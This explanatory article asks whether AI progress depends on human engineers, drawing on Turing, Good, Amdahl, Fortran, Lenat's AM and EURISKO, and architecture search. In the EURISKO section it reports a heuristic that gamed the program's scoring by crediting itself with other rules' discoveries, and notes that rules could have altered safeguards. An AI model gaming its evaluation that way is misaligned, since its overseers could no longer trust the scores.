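# Whether AI progress depends on human engineers

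## The argument that AI needs its human builders

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that used to take human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. The most prominent AI systems of the 2020s are large language models, which work on text and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. These systems have improved quickly, and until very recently people devised all the training methods, wrote the code, designed the chips and ran the experiments. Some observers conclude that AI will need human engineers for as long as it keeps improving. Others reply that designing AI is like any other work and that AI can learn to do it. The debate is older than the electronic computer, but it now has practical importance because AI companies use their own models to do part of their research.

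### How a model is made, and by whom

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds it an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, which researchers call the loss. This takes thousands of specialised chips and can last for months. Further training uses worked examples, human ratings of the model's answers, and problems with checkable solutions. The result is a usable assistant or an agent, meaning a model that runs code and uses tools over many steps to complete a task.

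Several kinds of workers build AI systems. Researchers propose changes to the method and design trials to see whether they help. Software engineers turn the method into code and look for bugs. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together, and chip architects, many of them at other companies, design the processors. Data workers, often contractors, write example answers, label material and rate the model's output. People who argue that AI needs its engineers tend to forget these data workers, who are not engineers.

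*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the company's own work into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. Favaro and Clark write that in both, Anthropic's Claude models are now good at carrying out tasks but much weaker at choosing them. They say people are still better at what they call research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, judge which results to trust and recognise a dead end.

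A laboratory can make a more capable model by using more computation ("compute") or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures efficiency gains by the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to the paper, better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

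AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into a model that the company releases or deploys. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test ideas and never become a product. Inference compute runs models that are already trained, including those that do research inside the laboratory. Inference compute can replace a human researcher's working hours, but experimental compute cannot, because any researcher, human or not, has to run the trial to find out whether an idea works.

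### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the case for a lasting need of people goes like this:

1. AI becomes more capable when algorithms, code and hardware improve.
2. People make those improvements.
3. So progress in AI depends on people.
4. So human engineers will stay indispensable for as long as progress continues.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about algorithms, code and hardware. The claim that people make the improvements was true for most of the field's history but is now only partly true. Even if it were still entirely true, it would not follow that people are indispensable, because knowing who does the work does not establish what would happen if they stopped. The argument is valid only with the added premise that people alone can do this work.

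The same reasoning has failed before. In the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* of February 1947, Alan Turing expected the machine he had designed, the ACE, to do the work of about 10,000 such people, and expected large-scale calculation by hand to die out. A few years earlier, one could have argued that human computers were indispensable to science because science needs calculations and people do the calculations. Both premises were true, but the conclusion turned out to be wrong. Turing also expected the machine to create work for a great number of able mathematicians, to put problems into a form it could handle, so people gained a new job, at least for a while, as they lost the old one. This one case shows that the form of the argument is unreliable, though not that AI research will be automated as hand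 calculation was.

A defender might prefer a more modest premise, that people do some necessary part of the work better or more cheaply than any machine. This is close to denying what Cunningham and colleagues call automatability, the state in which AI could make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. They add that automatability does not imply automation. A company might keep employing researchers it could replace, because new methods spread slowly or because regulators require it. So the fact that a company employs many engineers is weak evidence that only engineers can do the work.

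### Three meanings of "depends"

A good deal of the confusion comes from the word "depends", which people use here for three different relations.

Dependence can mean necessity, in which case progress would stop if every person left the laboratory. The word "indispensable" requires this meaning, which is also the hardest to test because no AI company has tried to continue its research without people.

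Progress can depend on an input in the sense that more of the input brings more progress. Economists measure this contribution by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers made algorithmic progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity would be 0.5.

Or it can mean that the input is the current bottleneck, the thing whose scarcity limits output however much of everything else one adds.

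Whether engineers contribute to AI progress, whether they are necessary for it, and whether they are its bottleneck are separate questions. A laboratory needs electricity, but one that already has enough gains nothing from more. An extra engineer may speed up a project that agents could have finished by themselves, so she contributes without being necessary. And when ideas are plentiful but chips are scarce, people may be necessary even though compute is the bottleneck.

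A little mathematics shows why past data settle so much less than one would hope. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form it reads

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, L is research labour, and λ and β are constants. If λ is above zero, more labour gives more progress. Set L to zero and progress is zero as well, so labour looks necessary. But that is an artefact of multiplying by L. Nobody observed a laboratory without people; the economist chose a formula in which such a laboratory produces nothing.

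Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability as another input to algorithmic improvement. This creates what they call the core feedback loop: better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. The result at zero labour now depends on how far AI capability can replace human labour, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If capable models can do everything researchers do, progress continues without researchers. If models can help with only some parts of research, human labour becomes the bottleneck, and extra inference compute yields less and less progress. Cunningham and colleagues give lack of taste as an example of such a gap. They also list experimental compute, inference compute, training compute and data as possible bottlenecks, so whether people or one of these other inputs limits AI progress is an empirical question.

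### Lovelace, Turing and Good

The classic source for the view that machines need their makers is Ada Lovelace's notes from the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Lovelace argued that people must supply the engine's method, not that they must already know the result. In the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as someone knew the series of operations to go through. Her claim is therefore narrower than the common reading, which is that a machine can produce nothing new. Similarly, engineers who train a language model specify a procedure for learning, but they do not specify, and often cannot predict, what the model will be able to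 do afterwards. Even if Lovelace was right about every machine ever built, it would not follow that only people can improve AI.

A century later, in the 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people around a computer into its masters, who would write its instruction tables (now called programs), and its servants, who would feed it cards, repair it and assemble the data it required. He expected the machine to take over both roles in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters could be replaced whenever one of their techniques became "at all stereotyped", because somebody could then write instructions for the machine to perform it by itself.

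He also saw that the masters might not cooperate. They might surround their work with mystery and meet any dangerous suggestion with excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish", a reaction he called a very real danger. This is a joke with a serious point about evidence. Engineers know their work better than anyone else does, and they also have a stake in its being irreplaceable. (AI companies have the opposite stake, since they sell the replacement. Their testimony deserves the same discount.)

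Turing answered the complaint that computers do only what they are told by saying that this described how people had used them up to then. A machine might start with instructions that allowed it to alter those instructions, and it might eventually get the desired results by methods that nobody had foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he also wrote that treating a machine's intelligence as a mere reflection of its creator's is like crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. The comparison is a good argument for giving the machine credit for its results, but a weaker argument that it can do without its builders, because a pupil may keep needing a teacher for a long time.

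Turing responded to Lovelace in 1950. He agreed that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but he denied that this showed it could not. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any digital machine that did have the ability. He also rejected a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us, replying that machines often surprised him. He thought people who hold this view assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

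Turing observed that people have seen thousands of machines, all of them limited and most built for one narrow purpose, and conclude that machines must be like that. Concluding that only people can improve AI because people have always made the improvements is the same kind of inference. Still, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He had shown that the premise lacked support, but he had not shown that it was false.

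The statistician I. J. Good argued more directly against this view in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

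If a machine surpasses people at everything, it follows by definition that it surpasses them at designing machines. But someone who thinks that AI research takes a specifically human gift will deny that anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine, and the definition gives them no reason to change their mind. The ability to design better machines also isn't enough to produce an intelligence explosion, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good also predicted, in a line that Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was built.

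Good's earlier version, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), may be the better one. It requires only that the machine be "good enough" to work on the design of a better machine. This is a much weaker requirement, because a system could be poor at most human activities and still be good at improving AI. One can also check whether any system has reached that point.

### Why a small human share can set the pace

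In most real cases, people and machines share the research, although both Good and the defenders of the engineers tend to speak as if only one or the other did it. A calculation from computer engineering is useful for these mixed cases. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the fashion for building computers out of many processors working in parallel. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went on housekeeping, which seemed to consist of steps that had to be done in sequence. He concluded that even if a separate processor handled the housekeeping, this overhead would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the ordinary speed. He argued that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

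Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name, as Saylor Academy gives it in its teaching material, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

If a research project takes 100 working days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a speed-up of 5. If AI could instantly do 95 days' worth of the original work, the project would take 5 days, a speed-up of 20.

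In the 28-day project, people did a fifth of the work by the old measure, but they now account for 20 of the 28 days. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the speed-up from 3.6 to 5. If people worked twice as fast and the AI's speed didn't change, the speed-up would rise to about 5.6. AI can therefore do 80% of a laboratory's work while people still set the pace. Anthropic describes something like this in its own offices, where Claude produces so much code that human review of it has become a new bottleneck.

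The formula assumes a fixed task, but organisations change their tasks. In a caption to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel notes that when engineers give a parallel machine a larger problem, the sequential part can shrink to a negligible share. A laboratory might likewise run many more experiments for each decision a person makes. The human share can also fall when machines take over some of the human work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer already reads each proposed code change before it is merged.

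Each further cut in the human share of the work increases its speed by more than the last. If the machine's part takes no time, cutting the human share from 100% to 20% makes the work 5 times faster, cutting it to 5% makes it 20 times faster, and cutting it to 1% makes it 100 times faster. At zero, compute or some other input sets the limit. The pace of AI progress therefore depends heavily on what the last few per cent consist of and whether machines can learn it. Anthropic's authors suggest research taste, which they suspect "might be just another AI capability" that systems lack for a time and then acquire.

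## Fortran and EURISKO: early automation of programmers' work

AI engineers spend much of their time writing code, and computers have taken over part of that job before. In the early 1950s most programmers believed that no machine could write an efficient program. By 1958 a system called Fortran was producing more than half the instructions for one of the main scientific computers of the day. Some twenty years later Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build programs that would find new ideas, and new ways of finding ideas, by themselves. Fortran plainly worked, but people still argue about Lenat's programs, partly because it is hard to tell how much of the work he did himself.

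### Coding by hand for the IBM 704

A processor carries out very small instructions, such as fetching the number at one address, adding the number at another, or going back to an earlier instruction if the result is negative. Before 1954 nearly all programmers wrote these instructions themselves, either as numeric codes (machine language) or with short names in place of the codes (assembly language). A single textbook formula could take a dozen instructions, and keeping track of the data was harder than programming the arithmetic. The IBM 704, a large computer announced in 1954, had three index registers, small stores that each hold a position in a table so that one instruction can work on entry after entry. In a calculation with many tables, the programmer had to plan what each register held at each moment and when to save its contents so it could be reused.

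Programmers thought of their work as a creative art that needed human inventiveness, and Backus, who led the Fortran project at IBM, agreed with them in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). The work was also expensive. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the cost of running the centre, and that share would grow as computers got cheaper. In late 1953, Backus proposed that IBM try to reduce these costs.

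Programmers already spoke of "automatic programming" in 1954, but many meant only the ability to refer to a storage location by name or to use a ready-made routine from a library. The most popular systems made the computer behave like a different, more convenient one, but it ran five or ten times slower. Laning and Zierler's system at MIT went further by accepting algebraic formulas, but it also slowed the machine down by a factor of about ten.

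Users could put up with this because the older machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the kind that handles very large and very small numbers together. They used routines instead, which were so slow that nobody noticed the waste elsewhere. Backus writes that inefficiencies had "nowhere to hide" on the 704, which had the circuits and did floating-point arithmetic ten times faster.

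The programmers had decent reasons for their doubts. Every automatic system they had tried was slow, and they knew from experience how hard it was to organise loops and addresses well. They had also heard a lot of salesmanship. Some promoters claimed their systems had almost human abilities to understand the user, when the systems did clerical work awkwardly. In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues described their plans to customers who had ordered a 704. Most of the listeners didn't believe the compiled programs would be efficient, and they had almost no suggestions to make. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus remembers a "firm belief" among almost all programmers that no automatic system could produce code even comparable to theirs. JAN Lee, who chaired that session, had just confessed to being one of the resisters.

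### From a formula to machine instructions

Backus's group thought that customers would reject Fortran if its programs ran at half the speed of hand-written ones. They therefore put most of their effort into efficiency and very little into the language, which they made up as they went along. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, give this example, which finds a root of a quadratic equation:

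`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One star means multiplication, two stars mean "to the power of", and SQRTF takes a square root. The programmer writes this line of Fortran, and a program called the compiler translates it into machine instructions. The compiler scans the formula once and gives each operation a level number, which fixes the order of calculation. It then removes unnecessary work. B/2.0 occurs twice, so the finished program computes it once and keeps the result. The compiler also squares a number by multiplying it by itself, which is quicker than calling the general routine for powers.

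Handling tables efficiently took more ingenuity. The obvious way to find the entry in row I and column J is to multiply J by the length of a column, then add I and the address of the first entry. This requires a multiplication for every lookup. A good programmer would notice that inside a loop each entry lies a fixed distance from the one before, and would add that distance to the previous address instead. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller wrote the section of the compiler that detected when this shortcut was safe, which required analysing the structure of the whole program.

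Nelson and Ziller's section of the compiler produced instructions for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. Lois Haibt's section then simulated the program, choosing branches at random, to estimate how often each part would run. Sheldon Best's section used these estimates to fit the program to the three real index registers. It handled the most frequently run parts first, so that most of the saving and reloading of registers happened in parts that seldom ran. Backus says that compilers didn't match Nelson and Ziller's work on loops until the middle or late 1960s.

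The compiler had about 25,000 instructions and took about 18 person-years to build. For two years, the group kept estimating that it needed six more months. People had worked out how a good programmer handles loops and registers and had written the method down, much as Turing predicted in 1947; the compiler itself did not learn. Yet Backus recalls that compiled programs contained changes he and his colleagues would not have thought of making as programmers, and some looked so odd that the group first took them for errors.

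### What Fortran saved

The 1957 paper reports one job in detail. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some more time with the manual, and wrote his program in four hours, using 47 Fortran statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong, so he traced the mistake to a statement he had written, corrected it and recompiled, and the new program was right. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the result would have run no faster.

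On an eight-hour day, that is 24 hours of coding compared with four. Backus and colleagues warn that a single case is seldom a good measure, especially when a system's developers pick it. Their example may have been a favorable one, because it yielded about 21 instructions per statement, while the average Backus reported the following year was seven. However, the thousand instructions may include library routines. Across their first programs, the group put the reduction in coding time at a factor of 4 to 20, but admitted that it was hard to estimate.

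Better evidence came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of its costs. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports that a debugged instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. The Fortran programs were about as long as hand-written ones, and users found they ran at about the same speed, so the sceptics had lost the argument about efficiency within a year of Fortran's release. In an April 1958 survey, more than half of 26 installations used Fortran for most of their problems.

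The cost of solving a whole problem fell by a smaller factor than the cost of programming. Backus puts programming and debugging at between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem by the old method. If that part costs a quarter of what it used to and the rest doesn't change, the same calculation Amdahl applied to time shows that the total cost falls to between 44% and 63% of its former level.

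### Why programmers did not disappear

In 1954, Fortran's developers wrote that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging." It did eliminate much of the coding done by hand, but the number of programmers in the United States has grown from a few thousand in the mid-1950s to well over a million now.

By reducing the labour needed to write a program, Fortran made more programs worth writing. If a program takes a quarter of the labour it once did, employment stays level when customers want four times as many programs and rises when they want more than that. Users soon applied Fortran to jet engines, nuclear reactors and weather forecasts. Early users included John McCarthy, who was writing a program to play chess, and Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester, who were writing one to prove theorems in geometry. Some of the people on such projects told Backus that the task would have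 been "virtually impossible" if they had also had to deal with machine code. Fortran was not the only cause of the growth in programming, since computers also became far cheaper and more numerous, and each new computer needed programs.

Extra demand for programs creates work for programmers only if people still have to do part of the job. With Fortran, people still had to decide what to compute, choose a numerical method, set it out step by step and judge whether the output made sense. In the 1957 job, the machine generated a thousand instructions that gave a wrong answer, and the programmer had to notice the error. Cheaper calculation also greatly increased demand for calculation, but machines could do the entire job of the human computers of the 1940s, so the extra work went to machines. The history of Fortran is therefore reassuring for programmers only to the extent that people still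 have to specify the problem, and the coding agents of the 2020s, which start from a request in ordinary English, do some of that too.

Backus also argued in 1958 that writing an efficient program is a kind of thinking, so progress in mechanising thought would improve automatic programming. He expected automatic programming, in turn, to let researchers build the very large programs that mechanising thought required. This resembles the feedback loop in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, except that people did the work at every step. When users complained about cryptic error messages and the lack of separate subroutines, Backus, Nelson and Ziller designed Fortran II, and Grace Mitchell wrote most of the new code.

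### AM, mathematics and Lisp

Lenat wanted to find out whether a program could decide what was worth looking for, a decision Fortran left to the programmer. His Stanford thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but sometimes don't. The program started from elementary ideas about sets. Some of its heuristics suggested new concepts to define or experiments to run, and others scored the results for usefulness and "interestingness". The program kept a ranked list of tasks, worked on the most promising one, and added whatever it found to its stock of concepts. It arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but nobody had given it to the program.

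AM then stopped making discoveries. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Rules that are good for exploring sets, for example, are not much help with prime numbers.

They thought AM had worked because its programming language, Lisp, is closely related to mathematics. McCarthy had designed Lisp with mathematical foundations in mind. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, a test for whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then applies the same test to the rest of each list. Without the comparison of elements, the code tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes like this often produced sensible mathematics. Heuristics have no such relation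 to Lisp, and when Lenat applied the same changes to them, he almost always got useless rules or worse.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a harsher account in 1984, arguing that Lenat's descriptions of AM were inconsistent. Lenat presented the program as a simple procedure that applied general rules, but some of the key discoveries seemed to depend on very specific rules, which he described too loosely for a reader to tell how much of each discovery they already contained. On this view, Lenat may have unintentionally put some of the results in himself. Lenat and Brown's explanation is more favorable to AM, but it also makes the program's success depend on a person's earlier decision to use Lisp.

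Other researchers could have settled some of this by rebuilding AM and removing parts of it. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. That is a little hard on Lenat, who spent years trying to explain and repair the program. Haase (1987) points out in *Discovery Systems* that such persistence was unusual in a field that tended to drop a project after a few good examples. But Haase also observes that the automated super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise never appeared.

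### Heuristics that changed other heuristics

Lenat conceived his second program, EURISKO, in 1976 to discover heuristics as well as concepts. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a new language for stating heuristics. AM would have needed one large block of Lisp code for a heuristic, but EURISKO divided it among dozens of labelled slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, and another held a fuller test. Other slots held its actions, its author, related heuristics that were more general or more specific, and its Worth, a number that measured how valuable it had been. Changing one slot now usually produced a heuristic that made sense, much as changing Lisp code had usually given AM a sensible concept.

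Because EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, a heuristic could work on other heuristics. One looked for anything that had succeeded a few times but failed far more often, and proposed narrower versions of it. It could do this to a mathematical operation, another heuristic, or itself. Others checked new heuristics for faults. For example, a heuristic's quick test for relevance is pointless if it takes longer than the full test, and Lenat writes that EURISKO often found this fault in heuristics that other heuristics had made.

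EURISKO had a crude equivalent of research taste. Lenat argued that a researcher who drops a subject as soon as progress slows will make only superficial discoveries. So EURISKO gave each broad topic its own list of tasks and stayed with a topic for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time. When one list grew much longer than the others, a heuristic could propose splitting it.

Lenat had hoped for more, and had stored the program's control procedure, the loop that picks topics, tasks and rules, in a form that EURISKO could modify. He reports that EURISKO's changes to it "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. So EURISKO could make itself better at discovery by improving its rules of thumb, but its recursive self-improvement did not extend to the procedure that used them.

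One new heuristic quickly rose to almost the highest possible Worth, the score EURISKO gave its rules, and Lenat could not at first see why. When he watched it run, he found that it waited until another rule had produced a valuable conjecture, then added its own name to the list of discoverers. A person had to find the problem because the program's own scoring rated the rule as excellent. EURISKO's rules could alter the program's code, so in principle they could also alter any safeguard. Lenat eventually set aside a small core of code that the rules could not change.

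### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with a tournament in which players designed fleets of warships under a fixed budget. The rules filled a thick book and allowed an enormous number of designs. Lenat gave EURISKO the rules, and it tested fleets in simulated battles and learned from the results. It settled on a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, which human players thought was ridiculous before they lost to it. The journalist George Johnson reports that EURISKO won easily in 1981 and became the top-ranked player in the United States, "with some help from its inventor." Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

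The organisers changed the rules for 1982. EURISKO designed a new fleet, helped by general lessons from the year before, and won again. Lenat then withdrew it because the organisers had told him they would end the tournament if it won a third time. The second victory is more impressive because it is hard to explain as a lucky exploit of a particular rulebook.

Lenat helped EURISKO by reviewing its results after every twelve hours or so of computing. He threw out heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. These percentages are only his impression, since nobody ran the program without him to see how far it would get.

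Lenat's role was very different from that of a Fortran user. The Fortran user supplied the goal and the procedure, and didn't need to choose among the compiler's ideas, because a translation either does what the statements specify or it doesn't. EURISKO set many of its own goals within a subject. For fleets, it also used simulated battles as an automatic scorer, a program that grades a proposed solution without human judgement. But no simulation could measure whether a new heuristic was good in general, so Lenat judged that himself every twelve hours. He had also designed the original language of slots, in which a small change was likely to produce a sensible rule, though EURISKO added some new kinds of slot itself.

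### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense. He had concluded that a program learns things close to the knowledge it already has, and that AM and EURISKO had too little knowledge to keep learning. Cyc's staff therefore wrote down everyday knowledge in a logical language, such as that people who die stay dead and that a parent is older than the child. Lenat expected that once the program had enough knowledge, it would be able to learn the rest by reading. People kept entering knowledge by hand for decades.

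An attempt to automate discovery had thus turned into Cyc, one of the most labour-intensive projects in AI. Language models have since picked up much of the same everyday knowledge by predicting text, although an observer of Cyc in the 1990s could have concluded that machines would always need people to tell them such things. People also wrote the text that the models learned from, but very few of them were engineers, and hardly any meant to teach a machine.

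## Machine search for designs: neural architecture search and AlphaEvolve

EURISKO did its best work designing warship fleets, where simulated battles could score a design without Lenat's help. AI researchers later applied the same approach to neural networks. One program proposes networks, another trains them and measures their accuracy, and the first learns from the scores. From 2016 this grew into a busy field called neural architecture search. Google now uses a related system, AlphaEvolve, on its data centres, chips and language model training.

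### A network that proposes networks

The architecture of a neural network is the arrangement of its layers: how many there are, what each one computes and how they connect. Experts used to choose it by experience and a lot of trial and error. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, described a way to automate the choice. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The search repeats four steps:

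1. A small network, the controller, writes out a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image.
2. A program builds the proposed network and trains it on 45,000 photographs.
3. The program tests the trained network on 5,000 other photographs and turns its accuracy into a reward.
4. An update rule makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward.

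The update rule comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. For a design a with reward R, the controller's adjustable numbers θ change in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(a)

where P(a) is the probability the controller gave to that design, b is a running average of earlier results, and ∇ is the direction in which changing θ raises log P(a) fastest. A design that beats the average becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less probable. The controller needs no theory of why a design is good.

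The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the search's duration as two weeks, while *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) lists 21 to 28 days. Even two weeks on 800 GPUs amounts to more than 11,000 GPU-days.

The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a comparable network designed by humans. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 photographs, so the difference is nine photographs. Another version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, using a parameter-saving technique that Zoph and Le did not use.

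Zoph and Le also did some of the work by hand. The best design the controller proposed had an error rate of 4.47%, and it reached 3.65% only after they added 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the image, and they tuned the training settings after the search.

The search did better on language. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, it found a component that lowered the best perplexity from 66.0 to 62.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The search tried at most 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible components. Zoph and Le also ran a random search on this task, and the controller beat it.

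### How well random designs do

Later methods needed far less computation. In 2019, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reported a search that took less than four hours on one GPU and found a network with an error rate of 2.82%. Many of the faster methods used weight sharing, in which all the candidate networks use one set of trained numbers, so researchers don't have to train each candidate from scratch. People invented these shortcuts, which also made it practical for outsiders to check the field's claims.

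Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew designs at random, stopped training the weak ones early and kept the best. This method reached an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On Penn Treebank, the two had almost the same perplexity, at 56.4 and 56.3. DARTS, another leading method, still beat random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

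This weakens the case for sophisticated controllers, but not for automation, because a random search is still a machine trying many designs and keeping the best one. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested how well random designs perform without any selection. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pairing, they trained eight networks that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same set of possible designs, using the same training recipe for both.

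In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the networks found by search did worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, search's largest gain over random networks was 0.69 percentage points. Changing the training recipe, for example by altering the images or training for longer, changed accuracy by more than three points. With the best recipe, one of eight random networks came within 0.25 points of the record.

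The explanation is the search space, the set of designs a search may consider. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the space that DARTS uses, and all reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. When they replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Experts had already designed the network's overall plan so well that the operations the search chose hardly mattered. Lenat's choice of Lisp had helped AM in much the same way.

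Yang and colleagues tested only methods that needed less than four GPU-days per search, so their result does not cover the huge search of 2016. It does show that a good network is poor evidence for a good search unless we know how good the network would have been without the search.

### Primer and the squared ReLU

A search can find more if people constrain it less, but most of what it tries fails. In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) at Google looked for a more efficient version of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Their search could build programs from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Of random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training.

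The team therefore filled the initial population with copies of the Transformer, which people at Google had designed in 2017. The search altered these copies, trained the results and made new variants from the better ones. It gave each program the same training budget and scored it by perplexity, so a change that slowed each training step could still improve the score if it sufficiently reduced the number of steps needed. After about 25,000 programs, the team retrained the top 100 and chose the best.

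The most useful change the search made in designing Primer was a small one. It squared the output of ReLU, a function common in Transformers that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With the change, an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0. Researchers had studied such functions before, but the Primer team knew of nobody who had shown that they help in Transformers. The other important change blends the data at each position in the text with the data from the two positions before it. At 500 million parameters (adjustable numbers), Primer matched an older Google model, T5, with 4.2 times less compute.

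This is a better case for machine search than the image networks, because the gain carried over to other programs, other texts and larger models. Squared ReLU also turns up in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. However, the search also made changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and at least one that generally made the model worse. People ran the tests that separated the useful changes from the rest. According to So and colleagues, one change to the proportions of the layers helped dramatically in models of about 35 million parameters, the size the search had used, but helped less in larger ones. The search had scored the small models correctly, but the team wanted changes that worked as well in larger models.

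### A language model as the source of changes

Random changes usually break a program, but a language model trained on a lot of code can make the sort of change a programmer might try. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines this ability with the older evolutionary method.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other programs and their scores. A language model then proposes an edit. In the original version, the small Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick suggestions and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. The system runs and scores the edited program, then adds it to the database for use in later rounds. Quick tests remove hopeless programs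 early, and the database keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not get stuck on one idea.

Earlier evolutionary systems needed people to write the rules for changing a program, but AlphaEvolve uses a language model for this. The team tested the system on matrix multiplication (multiplying tables of numbers), removing one part at a time. Results got worse when they used only a small language model, took the background information out of the prompt, or stopped building on earlier programs. Better language models therefore improve AlphaEvolve, which is a small instance of the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

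AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for a general method of this kind was 49, from an algorithm that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

### Effects on Google's data centres, training and chips

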